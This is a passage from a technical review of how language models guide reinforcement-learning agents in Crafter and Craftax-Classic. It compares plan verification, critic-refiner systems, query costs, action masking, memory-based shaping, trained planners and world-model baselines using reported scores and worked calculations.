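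A system can also catch mistakes before the agent acts by checking the plan. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that checking a plan is easier than making one for language models. It should be easier because the checker only has to follow the steps in order, but they argue that the difficulty of the underlying problem is largely irrelevant if a model answers by recalling similar text.

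GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In one setup, it criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound verifier (a program whose verdicts are always correct) reported the first error. In a third, GPT-4 received no criticism and answered the same question up to 25 times until the verifier accepted an answer.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier names first error | Up to 25 answers, verifier accepts one |
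|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Colour a graph | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-checking made results worse on three of the four tasks. In a separate graph-colouring test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so a system that relied on its verdicts would keep discarding valid solutions.

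Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and checking them with a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Their Blocksworld results don't fit this conclusion well, since GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when the verifier only marked answers wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. Of the four tasks, Blocksworld is also the most similar to arranging subgoals, because its errors are often unmet prerequisites.

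*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) develops this view into a general design, in which language models suggest plans and outside programs or people check them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that a simulator sometimes serves as the sound verifier. In RL, the environment always does some of this checking, because an agent without a pickaxe can't mine stone, whatever its plan. But each test in the environment takes practice, which the language model was supposed to reduce.

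*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from self-checking. The prompt gives the model the formal rules and tells it to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. With this prompt and a majority vote over five checks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A perfect verifier would have brought it to 91.5%.

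They then removed parts of the checking prompt, using problems with up to seven blocks:

| What the checking prompt contained | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules, procedure, worked examples and five votes | 84.6% |
| Rules and procedure | 79.5% |
| Procedure only | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general request to reason through the plan | 57.5% |

Before any checking, about 56% of the answers were right. A general request to check the plan barely helped, but a mechanical checking procedure helped a lot. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model accepted. The method's success also depends on the model. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, did not improve its results on Blocksworld.

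A checker's value depends on which answers it accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose 60% of a model's plans are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right plans and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 plans, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so the share of right plans rises from 60% to 82% among those accepted. If the checker accepted 90% of the wrong plans too, the share would stay at 60%.

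Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. The Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of their answers, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

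Newer models plan better, which can leave less for a checker to correct. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses a team of language-model agents that work in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. This raised GPT-5-mini's average success on a planning benchmark from 76.6% to 91.6% and helped GPT-5.4 substantially, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without it. Corrêa and colleagues found in their tests that the best language models rivalled conventional planners, but they still checked every plan with a program because a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid.

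An outside checker can also be wrong if its model of the environment is inaccurate. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot's vision-language model proposes plans, and a learned simulation predicts the result of each one before the robot moves. The proposed plans were correct in 93% of episodes, and checking raised this to 100%. With a weaker simulation, the robot ran out of replanning attempts in 38% of cases and carried out an unapproved plan. Those plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the approved ones (59%), so the weaker simulation's approval was of very little use.

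### How SGA-ACR corrects a plan

Fan and colleagues combined all three kinds of correction in SGA-ACR (Subgoal Graph-Augmented Actor-Critic-Refiner), a system for Crafter. Before training, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's source code, and extracts 22 subgoals, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it produces. A program then joins the subgoals into a graph of prerequisites. The model also writes an entry for each kind of object, such as trees and zombies, listing the subgoals that the object is useful for.

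Fan and colleagues report that the graph matches the game's rules, but it omits some of them. It contains no quantities, so it shows that making a table requires wood but not how much. For an iron pickaxe, it lists wood, coal, iron and a furnace, but not the table that must also be nearby.

During training, SGA-ACR repeats these steps:

1. **Look up facts.** A program describes the scene in words and retrieves the entry for every object in view.
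2. **Propose.** A language model, the proposer, writes three candidate plans of three subgoals each, with a one-sentence reason for each plan.
3. **Criticise.** The critic checks that each subgoal is on the permitted list, that its prerequisites hold, and that the order makes sense. It ranks the plans and states whether the best one needs changing.
4. **Refine.** If the answer is yes, the refiner reads all three plans and the criticism, then writes a final plan. If the answer is no, the system uses the top-ranked plan unchanged.
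5. **Act.** The policy receives an embedding of the plan and chooses every action. It trains with PPO.
6. **Track.** A program compares each description of the scene with the one before. If the change matches a subgoal in the plan, the agent earns an extra reward of 0.2, but only for the first completion within that plan.

The system makes a new plan after 100 steps, or sooner if the agent completes all three subgoals. Each new plan makes the rewards available again, so the agent can earn another 0.2 for collecting wood if the plan includes it.

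SGA-ACR uses one model, Qwen3-8B, as proposer, critic and refiner, with different prompts and retrieved facts. The model therefore checks its own plans with guidance, which is closer to Bohnet and colleagues' method than to using a sound outside verifier.

### Feeding success rates back

The tracker also tells the language model what the agent can do. For each subgoal v it keeps two counts and computes

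success rate = (times achieved) / (times planned).

Suppose the system has planned "make stone pickaxe" 40 times and the agent has achieved it 10 times, a rate of 25%. When the next plan includes it, the planned count rises to 41 and the rate drops to 10/41 = 24.4%. If the agent then makes the pickaxe, the rate rises to 11/41 = 26.8%.

The prompt shows these percentages beside the graph. Fan and colleagues intend the model to favour subgoals with higher rates, moving gradually from easy ones to hard ones. This differs from methods based on learning progress, which avoid subgoals an agent has already mastered. SGA-ACR instead relies on a list, also in the prompt, of achievements still to be unlocked.

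The rate is an average over all of training, so it lags behind the agent's current ability. If the agent in the example succeeded at its next 40 attempts, the rate would still be only 50/80 = 62.5%. The published rule also adds to the achieved count whenever the tracker detects a completion. Unless the program counts only the first completion in each plan, an easy subgoal such as collecting wood could have a rate above 100%.

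### What each part contributed

Fan and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and trained each version for one million steps. The table gives Crafter scores with their standard deviations.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 ± 1.2 |
| No success rates | 16.8 ± 0.8 |
| Refine every plan | 16.7 ± 1.1 |
| No facts about objects | 16.4 ± 1.0 |
| No extra reward | 16.1 ± 1.1 |
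| Passages of text in place of the graph and object entries | 15.8 ± 1.4 |
| Extra reward for every completion | 15.5 ± 1.4 |
| One model writes the plan, with all the facts | 15.4 ± 1.4 |
| No refiner | 15.3 ± 1.5 |
| No graph | 14.8 ± 1.3 |
| Random choice among the proposer's plans | 14.0 ± 1.4 |
| No critic | 13.9 ± 1.3 |
| No environment information | 13.1 ± 1.8 |

The differences among the first few rows are too small to interpret with much confidence. Removing the environment information caused the largest loss, 4.5 points. Supplying it as plain passages of text recovered 2.7 of those points, so much of the benefit came from having the information and a smaller part came from organising it.

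The critic and the refiner helped only when used together. Without the refiner, the system scored about the same as one model writing a single plan. Without the critic, it scored 1.5 points less than that, which suggests that rewriting plans without specific criticism is worse than leaving them unchanged.

Self-checking worked better here than Lu, Teehan and colleagues' work on Qwen3 would suggest. One possible reason is that SGA-ACR's critic compares each subgoal with a list of prerequisites, much as Bohnet and colleagues' prompt requires. Another is that SGA-ACR limits each answer to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves the model little room to check its work while planning.

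Rewarding the agent every time it completed a subgoal was no better than giving no extra reward, and possibly worse. Fan and colleagues explain that the agent increasingly repeats subgoals. They also write that rewarding only first completions does not change which policy is best, but this is not guaranteed because the reward is not potential-based.

### Common sense without knowledge of the game

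The version without environment information comes closest in these experiments to testing the language model's common sense alone. Qwen3-8B had neither the graph nor the entries about objects, and the agent scored 13.1. Judging whether that is good requires the same learner's score without a language model.

SGA-ACR's learner is PPO with a ResNet, a deep network for processing images. Fan and colleagues took this version from Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*. In Fan and colleagues' own comparison, it scored 14.9 ± 1.4 with no language model. Common sense alone therefore brought no visible benefit and may have done some harm, although the gap of 1.8 points is within the variation between runs. The full system gained 2.7 points over the same learner. (The paper's text puts this lead at 13.5%, but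 the scores in its table give 18%.)

The conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Fan and colleagues also list an ordinary version of PPO at 11.3, which would make 13.1 look like an improvement. Moon and colleagues raised PPO's score from 8.17 to 15.60 with a larger network and two kinds of normalisation, which keep the network's internal values and training targets on a steady scale. Zhang and Lu report only 4.6 for PPO. All these figures are for one million steps of the same game, and the differences between versions of PPO are larger than any gain from SGA-ACR's language models.

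The result of 13.1 comes from one fairly small model, however, and may not hold for larger models, which might know more about games like Crafter. Fan and colleagues tried models with up to 235 billion parameters in the full system, where size made little difference, but not in the version without environment information.

The agents also trained on Crafter's reward for each new achievement, which already guides them towards useful behaviour. ELLM's common-sense suggestions could help more because its agents received no reward from the game during pretraining.

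Environment information isn't always available either. Crafter has a published paper and readable source code, while a robot entering an unfamiliar house has neither. Fan and colleagues call the dependence on this information a limitation and suggest learning the graph from experience.

### When refining makes a plan worse

The full system runs the refiner only when the critic flags a plan for revision. Having it rewrite every plan lowered the score from 17.6 to 16.7. The version with no refiner scored 15.3, so refining helped overall, but some of it was unnecessary.

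Fan and colleagues give two examples of the refiner making a plan worse. In one, the top-ranked plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe, and the critic had found every step feasible. The refiner changed the plan to collecting stone, placing a furnace and making the pickaxe, which left out the table that the pickaxe requires. This was the second-ranked plan, which the critic had rejected because it lacked the table. In the other example, the refiner dropped a wooden sword from a sound plan to make room for a furnace.

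The refiner is allowed to leave a good plan unchanged, but its prompt also contains two other plans and a request for a final answer. According to Fan and colleagues, the refiner changes good plans because language models generally tend to revise satisfactory work. Because every plan has exactly three subgoals, adding a step from another plan means removing one that may be essential.

Refining only the plans that the critic flags can work better than refining every plan. Suppose 60% of plans are good, and the refiner repairs 60% of the faulty ones but spoils 20% of the good ones. Refining every plan raises the share of good plans to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72%. If the critic passes 90% of the faulty plans and only 10% of the good ones to the refiner, the share rises to about 80%. Unnecessary refining can do more damage when more of the original plans are good.

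The critic can also be wrong. In another printed case, the top-ranked plan was to collect stone and make a stone pickaxe and a stone sword. The critic noted that the plan needed a table that was not there, but answered that no change was necessary. Such a plan can still work, because the policy can learn some of the missing steps. In a different episode, the trained agent had only the two stone tools as subgoals, and it gathered wood and built the table itself.

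## Reducing calls to the language model

Checking and revising plans adds queries to the language model. SGA-ACR makes two or three for every new plan, and ELLM makes one at every step. Several techniques reduce the number of queries, but most make the guidance slower to respond to what the agent is doing.

### What the queries cost

Suppose an agent trains for one million steps. Each query sends the language model 1,000 tokens, enough for a few examples and a description of the scene, and the model returns 100. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists this small model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so one query costs $0.00015. Each query took about 0.84 seconds in *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026).

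| When the agent queries the model | Queries | Price | Waiting time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000,000 | $150 | 9.7 days |
| Every 200 steps | 5,000 | $0.75 | 70 minutes |
| Once | 1 | $0.00015 | Under a second |

A single query that asks for a whole program would be longer. With 5,000 tokens in each direction, it would cost about 0.3 cents.

Querying at every step would cost only $150 for one run, but a study with four versions of a method and five runs of each would cost $3,000. Some models cost more. At the prices in the blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, a million such queries would cost $210 off-peak and $420 at peak times.

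Waiting for the language model is often the bigger problem. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. They ran 256 copies of the game at once and reached 13,530 steps per second, or a million steps in 74 seconds. Querying the language model at every step would add 55 minutes, even with 256 queries at a time.

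### Reusing answers

The simplest way to reduce calls is to store each answer and reuse it when the same question comes up again, as ELLM can do with its yes/no questions. A program can also keep using an answer until it is out of date. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* applies this to a scheduling program that uses a language model to forecast new arrivals. Querying the model separately for every simulated future took 7,191 queries per episode. Sharing one forecast among all the simulations at each step reduced this to 393. Keeping the forecast for later steps, until the real arrivals differed too much from it or it no longer reached far enough ahead, reduced it to 18.

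A subgoal planner could follow the same rule and keep its plan until something unexpected happens. But the agent would continue with an outdated plan if a change was too small to trigger a new query.

It is hard to decide when an agent should query the language model. In their BabyAI experiments, Shihab and colleagues tried querying it whenever the agent was uncertain. The agent's uncertainty was above the threshold in almost every state, so it kept querying the model and did worse than an agent that never did. With the smaller language model as adviser, their own controller made about 75 queries over 60 episodes of the first task, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always queried. On the second task, the advice brought no measurable benefit, but the controller still made nearly as many queries as on the first.

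A system can also get everything it needs from the language model before training. SAMA trains its policy on subgoals the language model has already written, and SCOPE uses its model only once, to write two functions. Neither system can get a new kind of subgoal from the model if the policy gets stuck during training.

### A program that returns goals

A program can respond to situations that no stored answer covers. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models wrote code for robot control, reusable skills and reward functions. Qi and colleagues applied the idea to goals in SGRL (Structured Goal-guided Reinforcement Learning), which works as follows:

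1. Before training, the language model DeepSeek-R1 designs a Python program, writes it, then reviews and corrects it. The prompt includes Crafter's achievements and the requirements for each tool and resource.
2. During training, the program reads a text description of the scene and returns three goals, with priority weights that add up to 1.
3. A network turns the goals and weights into an embedding, which the policy receives along with its observation.
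4. When a goal appears for the first time, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the actions that could serve it. SGRL stores the list and uses it to restrict the policy's choices.
5. Every two million steps, the language model reads the program and a record of the agent's progress, then changes the weights and nothing else.

For an agent with a stone pickaxe and little water, the program might return "drink water" with a weight of 0.5, "collect iron" with 0.3 and "collect diamond" with 0.2. The agent can't collect a diamond yet, but Qi and colleagues suspect that SGRL's results come mainly from giving distant goals small weights early, which leads the agent to start exploring toward them sooner.

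### Masking actions

The restriction in step 4 is an action mask, a list that contains 1 for each permitted action and 0 for each forbidden one. The policy network scores every action and converts the scores into probabilities. SGRL replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, so its probability is almost zero.

An action is permitted if it serves any of the current goals. Suppose the goals are to drink water, mine iron and make a stone pickaxe. Six of Crafter's 17 actions serve at least one of them: the four moves, "do", and making the pickaxe. An agent choosing at random would need an average of 6³ = 216 attempts to produce a particular sequence of three permitted actions, compared with 17³ = 4,913 without the mask.

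A mask can also forbid an action that the agent needs. Qi and colleagues' prompt lists only sleeping as an action for the goal "sleep". If sleep were the agent's only goal, it could not run from a zombie or place stones around itself.

SGRL therefore lets forbidden actions back in at random. At step t of a run with T steps, each one becomes available with probability ξ:

- ξ = ½ [1 + cos(πt / 0.4T)] for the first 40% of training
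- ξ = ½ [1 − cos(π(t − 0.4T) / 0.4T)] for the next 40%
- ξ = 1 for the last 20%

The table works this out for the example above in a run of five million steps.

| Step | Calculation | ξ | Actions available on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | ½ (1 + cos 90°) | 0.5 | 11.5 of 17 |
| 2 million | ½ (1 − cos 0°) | 0 | 6 of 17 |
| 4 million | ½ (1 − cos 180°) | 1 | 17 of 17 |

At the start, ξ is also 1, so the mask has no effect when the agent has learned least. It is strictest two-fifths of the way through training. Qi and colleagues also tried schedules that started strict. With one that relaxed the mask at a steady rate, the agent reached some difficult achievements sooner but later levelled off. The version that relaxed the mask quickly was the only one in which the agent never collected a diamond in ten million steps.

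### SGRL's results

The table shows scores after five million steps, averaged over five runs for the methods that Qi and colleagues trained themselves.

| Method | Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Steps per second in Craftax-Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 30.5 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.2 ± 1.8 | 28.5 ± 2.3 | 30 |
| ELLM | – | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 90 |
| PPO | 18.5 ± 6.1 | 24.8 ± 5.7 | 13,530 |

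In Craftax-Classic, Qi and colleagues limited ELLM and AdaRefiner to one query every 200 steps to save time and money. ELLM normally queries its model at every step and AdaRefiner every 20 steps, so the comparison shows how the methods perform with few queries, not how well ELLM and AdaRefiner can do. AdaRefiner's Crafter score comes from its original paper, where it made its usual number of queries to GPT-4. SGRL's lead was 2.3 points in Crafter, compared with 5.3 in Craftax-Classic.

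SGRL collected its first diamond in Craftax-Classic after about 3.7 million steps, while the other methods had collected none by five million. At the speeds in the table, five million steps take SGRL 45 minutes, compared with 15 hours for ELLM, 46 hours for AdaRefiner and six minutes for PPO, which doesn't use a language model.

An agent with no language model could therefore practise for about 36 million steps in the time SGRL takes for five million. That makes SGRL's higher score for the same number of steps less valuable in a game this fast. In the original Crafter, which is a slow game, SGRL ran at 100 steps per second and PPO at 120, so the slowdown was small.

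Qi and colleagues also removed or changed parts of SGRL:

| Version | Score at 5 million steps | Score at 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.8 | 43.9 |
| Mask always strict | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| No mask | 30.9 | 40.0 |
| No priority weights | 30.4 | 35.3 |

The strict mask worked just as well for the first five million steps, but by ten million it was worse than no mask. Removing the weights caused the largest loss. None of these versions kept the original weights throughout training, so the results do not measure how much the later queries contributed.

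Those later queries can't change the program's logic. If the program leaves out a necessary subgoal, as ELLM's model left out the wooden pickaxe, new weights won't add it. The program also contains one game's recipes, so a change in the rules would require a new program.

### Storing successful paths

An agent's own successes can replace some of the language model's advice. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) presents a short version of the method used in MIRA. Before training, the language model supplies subgoals and short example paths, which the system stores in a memory graph. The graph links each goal to its subgoals and each subgoal to paths that reach it. The agent adds its own successful paths as it learns, and the system deletes unused entries. The system queries the language model again only if the memory has provided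 no useful guidance for several episodes in a row.

The system compares each of the agent's actions with a stored path and calculates a utility,

U = (estimated reward of the path) × (overlap between the goals) × (similarity of the behaviour).

The overlap is the number of terms the two goals share, divided by the number of distinct terms across both. "Reach door" and "unlock door" share one term of three, so their overlap is 1/3. If, for illustration, the reward is 0.9 and the similarity is 0.8, U is 0.24.

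The policy then learns from Ã = A + ξU, where A is the advantage. This is MIRA's formula without the changing weight on A. Early in training, when the agent has rarely received a reward, A might be only 0.02. With ξ = 0.5 and U = 0.24, Ã is 0.14, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

This leaves the task's reward unchanged, so the agent's estimates of future reward still come from real outcomes. The policy can still be biased, however, because the advantage determines which actions the agent learns to repeat, and the added terms don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. In MIRA, ξ shrinks to zero, which removes the bias. In the shorter paper, Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that U becomes negligible on its own as A becomes more reliable. That is not obvious, since advantages also tend to shrink as a policy improves.

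The shorter paper's tests are preliminary and cover only two small grid worlds. In FrozenLake, the method learned faster than PPO, but PPO eventually reached the same return. In DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, the trained agent succeeded in 95.3% of episodes on new layouts. LLM4Teach, which queries a language model throughout training, succeeded in 97.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

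The longer MIRA paper adds four small tasks, with four runs of each. In a DoorKey variant with distracting objects, Nourzad and Joe-Wong found that MIRA needed about 30 queries per run to reach a final return similar to LLM4Teach's, which took more than 500. In ordinary DoorKey, agents that could make 20 queries during training learned faster than those that could make 10. Agents that relied entirely on advice obtained before training were slower still, but beat PPO.

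The memory is less adaptable than these query counts suggest. The system matches stored paths to the layout of the current map, so a path through one set of rooms is of little use in another. Nourzad and Joe-Wong suggest Crafter as a future test, which would be demanding because every episode takes place in a new world.

### Training a smaller planner

Another approach is to train a planner that needs less computation and to keep it available throughout. SCOPE's manager, a small network, is one such planner. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) uses language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained to copy recorded subgoals. The system calls its planner only when a subgoal ends, but this reduces calls only partly because a language model also chooses every action.

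A planner that learns by imitation may do poorly on new kinds of task. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the whole system scored 67.6% on familiar kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and 30.7% on unfamiliar ones. Some of that drop may come from the part that chooses actions rather than from the planner.

Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *HERAKLES*, instead train the planner by RL while it directs the agent. The planner is Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A policy with about 2 million parameters gradually takes over its work:

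1. A version of MAGELLAN uses learning progress to pick a goal, such as placing a table.
2. The planner reads a description of the scene. It chooses either a single action, such as "move left", or a skill that the small policy can already perform.
3. The small policy carries out the skill until it succeeds or runs out of time, and the planner chooses again.
4. If the sequence reaches the goal, the planner receives a reward. It learns with POAD, a version of PPO for language models.
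5. The small policy learns to reproduce the whole sequence of actions by itself. Once it succeeds often enough, "place table" becomes a new skill that the planner can call.

At first, the planner has to guide the agent to a tree, have it chop wood and then have it build the table. Later it can call "collect wood" twice before building, and eventually it needs only one call to "place table". The planner earns more by making fewer calls, because its reward shrinks with each one. If each extra call multiplies the reward by 0.95, reaching the goal on the tenth call earns 0.63, while reaching it on the second earns 0.95.

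A separately trained version of the language model estimates the small policy's chance of success, C, for each skill in the current state. A skill that meets some minimum requirements appears among the planner's options with probability max(C, ε), where ε is small. Because this probability is never below ε, HERAKLES sometimes tries skills that SayCan's rule would avoid.

Carta and colleagues trained HERAKLES for 250,000 steps in a version of Crafter with 17 goals and no hunger or enemies. It scored 39.1, compared with 23.6 for a language model trained with POAD that chose every action itself. That model made a wooden pickaxe in 75% of attempts, against 47% for HERAKLES, so HERAKLES's lead came from other goals, especially ones that need longer sequences. The size of the lead is uncertain, because the full HERAKLES system scored only about 15 after the same number of steps in another experiment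 in the same paper.

HERAKLES could combine its skills in new ways. It collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts without having trained on that goal, while the model that chose every action did so in 7%. But a skill runs without the planner until it ends, so the planner can't react to a change partway through. People also have to supply the list of goals and a test for each one.

HERAKLES made fewer planner calls but took longer to train than the model that chose every action. Both used four H100 graphics processors, HERAKLES for 200 hours and the other model for 60. About a third of HERAKLES's time went to loading and data handling that Carta and colleagues had not optimised. The small policy also has to keep training on old skills. When Carta and colleagues left examples of other goals out of its updates, the score in that experiment fell from about 15 to 10.

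Park and Kwon's results raise doubts about training planners with RL. In ScienceWorld, systems with RL-trained planners typically scored lower than those whose planners copied recorded subgoals. HERAKLES may avoid some of this instability because its planner chooses only from a list of available actions and skills, and is penalized for moving far from the original language model. Neither paper tests this explanation.

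## How much experience is saved

HERAKLES took the same number of environment steps as the model it beat but trained for more than three times as long. Researchers usually count only the steps, and claims that a language model makes an agent more sample-efficient are based on that count.

### Defining the saving

Suppose method A uses a language model and method B does not. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the numbers of environment steps they need to reach performance x, then

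saving(x) = N_B(x) / N_A(x).

A saving of 2 means that A needs half as many steps as B. The result depends on the choice of x, as two invented learning curves show:

| Environment steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 400,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 800,000 | 12% | 10% |
| 1,200,000 | 13% | 13% |
| 1,600,000 | 13% | 15% |

A needs 100,000 steps to reach 5% and B needs 400,000, a saving factor of 4. The factor falls to 2 at 10% and to 1 at 13%, and it is undefined at 15% because A never reaches that level. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can report any of these figures, so it is fairer to fix several thresholds in advance.

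The saving also depends on the chosen threshold in real learning curves. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents on Craftax-Classic, neither of which uses a language model. The new agent earned 63.1% of the maximum reward after 500,000 steps. The older one earned 54.3% after the same number of steps and 68.6% after a million. If the older agent improved linearly between those points, it reached 63.1% at about 810,000 steps, 1.6 times as many as the new agent needed. With 68.6% as the threshold, the same kind of estimate gives a ratio of only 1.3.

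The ratio also cannot be calculated when the baseline never reaches the threshold. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a pretrained model writes a "reward machine", a set of stages with rewards for moving from one to the next. The test was a 3D game inspired by Minecraft that rewards the agent only for mining a diamond. PPO with the reward machine learned the whole sequence from wood to diamond, while plain PPO made almost no progress. In such a case, we can say only that the saving is greater than B's total number of steps divided by the number A needed.

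A baseline that fails after a given number of training steps may succeed with more, at least if it gets some reward along the way. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained plain PPO for 100 billion steps on Craftax-Classic, which rewards earlier achievements as well as collecting a diamond. After 10 billion steps, the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes.

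### Crafter after one million steps

Fan and colleagues compare SGA-ACR with several other methods, including AdaRefiner. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

| Method | Uses a language model | Score (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR | Yes | 17.6 ± 1.2 | 11.1 ± 1.3 |
| PPO with a larger network | No | 14.9 ± 1.4 | 10.2 ± 1.3 |
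| DreamerV3 | No | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| AdaRefiner | Yes | 14.3 ± 1.6 | 10.1 ± 1.3 |
| Plain PPO | No | 11.3 ± 1.2 | 9.5 ± 0.9 |

DreamerV3 comes first on reward but third on score. The reward roughly equals the number of achievements per episode, while the score gives extra weight to rare ones.

Suppose one agent unlocks 12 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other 10. Another unlocks 10 in every episode and each of the other 12 in 5% of episodes. The first agent averages more achievements per episode (12 versus 10.6) but has a lower score (11.4% versus 20.7%).

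The two measures can also cover different parts of training. Moon and colleagues compute the score from every training episode but the reward from only the last 100,000 steps. An agent that starts slowly and finishes well therefore looks better on reward than on score.

DreamerV3's lead on reward is uncertain. The standard deviation of its reward is large, and when Moon and colleagues trained DreamerV3 themselves, it earned 10.9, slightly less than SGA-ACR.

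The table gives only one point on each learning curve, so it doesn't show how many steps SGA-ACR saves. It also leaves out a stronger method that was already available.

### Achievement Distillation

In 2023, Moon and colleagues built a method called Achievement Distillation on the larger PPO network. It uses no language model, and after one million steps of Crafter it reached a score of 21.8% and a reward of 12.6, both higher than any in the table. Fan and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

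Achievement Distillation works by improving the network's internal summary of each image. Moon and colleagues first checked how much PPO's summaries revealed about what the agent would achieve next. A simple classifier that saw only the summary picked the right achievement out of 22 in 44.9% of cases. They then added three things to PPO:

1. **Prediction within an episode.** Crafter gives a reward for each new achievement, so a recorded episode shows when the agent unlocked one. The network learns to make its summary of each moment, together with the action taken, resemble its summary of the next achievement.
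2. **Matching between episodes.** The method pairs up achievements from two episodes that look alike, and trains the network to summarise them in similar ways. This helps it ignore details of a particular map.
3. **Memory.** The policy receives a summary of the last achievement as an extra input.

Achievement Distillation's first addition raised the score from 15.6% to 19.0%, the second to 20.4% and the third to 21.8%. The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6%. SGA-ACR started from nearly the same learner and gained 2.7 points, compared with 6.2 for Achievement Distillation. A version of Achievement Distillation with only a million parameters scored 17.1%, close to SGA-ACR's result.

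Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) left Achievement Distillation out of their comparison in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* because they think it uses outside knowledge of how Crafter's achievements depend on each other. Moon and colleagues write that their Achievement Distillation agent doesn't know even the number of achievements in advance, though their method does assume that rewards mark achievements and that every episode has the same structure. SGA-ACR's language model was given the game's paper and part of its code, so the objection about outside knowledge is no reason to leave Achievement Distillation out of a comparison with SGA-ACR.

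### Practising in an imagined game

A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. If the model is good, the agent can practise on its predictions, which don't count as environment steps. Dedieu and colleagues built theirs from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but trained it only on the game.

The agent learns only from real play for the first 200,000 steps, while the world model trains alongside it, and then from both real and imagined play. When it used imagined play from the start, before the model was accurate, its final result fell by half. Another improvement came from having the world model divide each image into 81 patches, one for each cell of the display, and store each new kind of patch in a list whose entries stay fixed.

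After one million steps of Craftax-Classic, the agent earned 67.4% of the maximum reward, or about 14.8 achievements out of 22. The human experts in Hafner's study earned 65.0%, or 14.3. But the experts had a higher score, 50.5% against the agent's 27.9%, because they reached the hard achievements more often. They had also practised beforehand, whereas the agent's score includes its early failures.

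The step count leaves out the agent's imagined practice. In the settings that Dedieu and colleagues published, the agent takes 144,000 imagined steps for every 4,608 real ones, or about 25 million over the last 800,000 real steps. The saving in real steps would still matter greatly for a robot that wears out, but it matters less in a fast simulator.

Kim and colleagues improved the same world model in 2026. It had often made errors, such as predicting that a cow would vanish or turn into two. Their version fills each patch of the next image by either copying a patch from the last image or generating a new one, and it can copy each old patch only once. It also represents each patch's position in time and space separately, which brought most of the improvement. The agent earned 72.5% of the maximum reward, or about 15.9 achievements, and had a score of 35.6%.

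| After one million steps | Game | Score (%) | Reward (of about 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR (uses language models) | Crafter | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Achievement Distillation | Crafter | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| Dedieu and colleagues' world model | Craftax-Classic | 27.9 | 14.8 |
| Kim and colleagues' world model | Craftax-Classic | 35.6 | 15.9 |

With five million steps, SGA-ACR's reward rose to 13.3 and its score to 29.6%, still below what Kim and colleagues' agent achieved in one million. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, report that their world-model agent reached a Crafter score of 58.1% within ten million steps, making it the first agent to exceed the human experts' score.

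None of these papers combines a world model with subgoals from a language model. The subgoals might help the agent collect more useful experience for the world model to learn from. Or they might add little, because an agent with a world model already finds most of what the subgoals would lead it to.

### Crafter and Craftax-Classic

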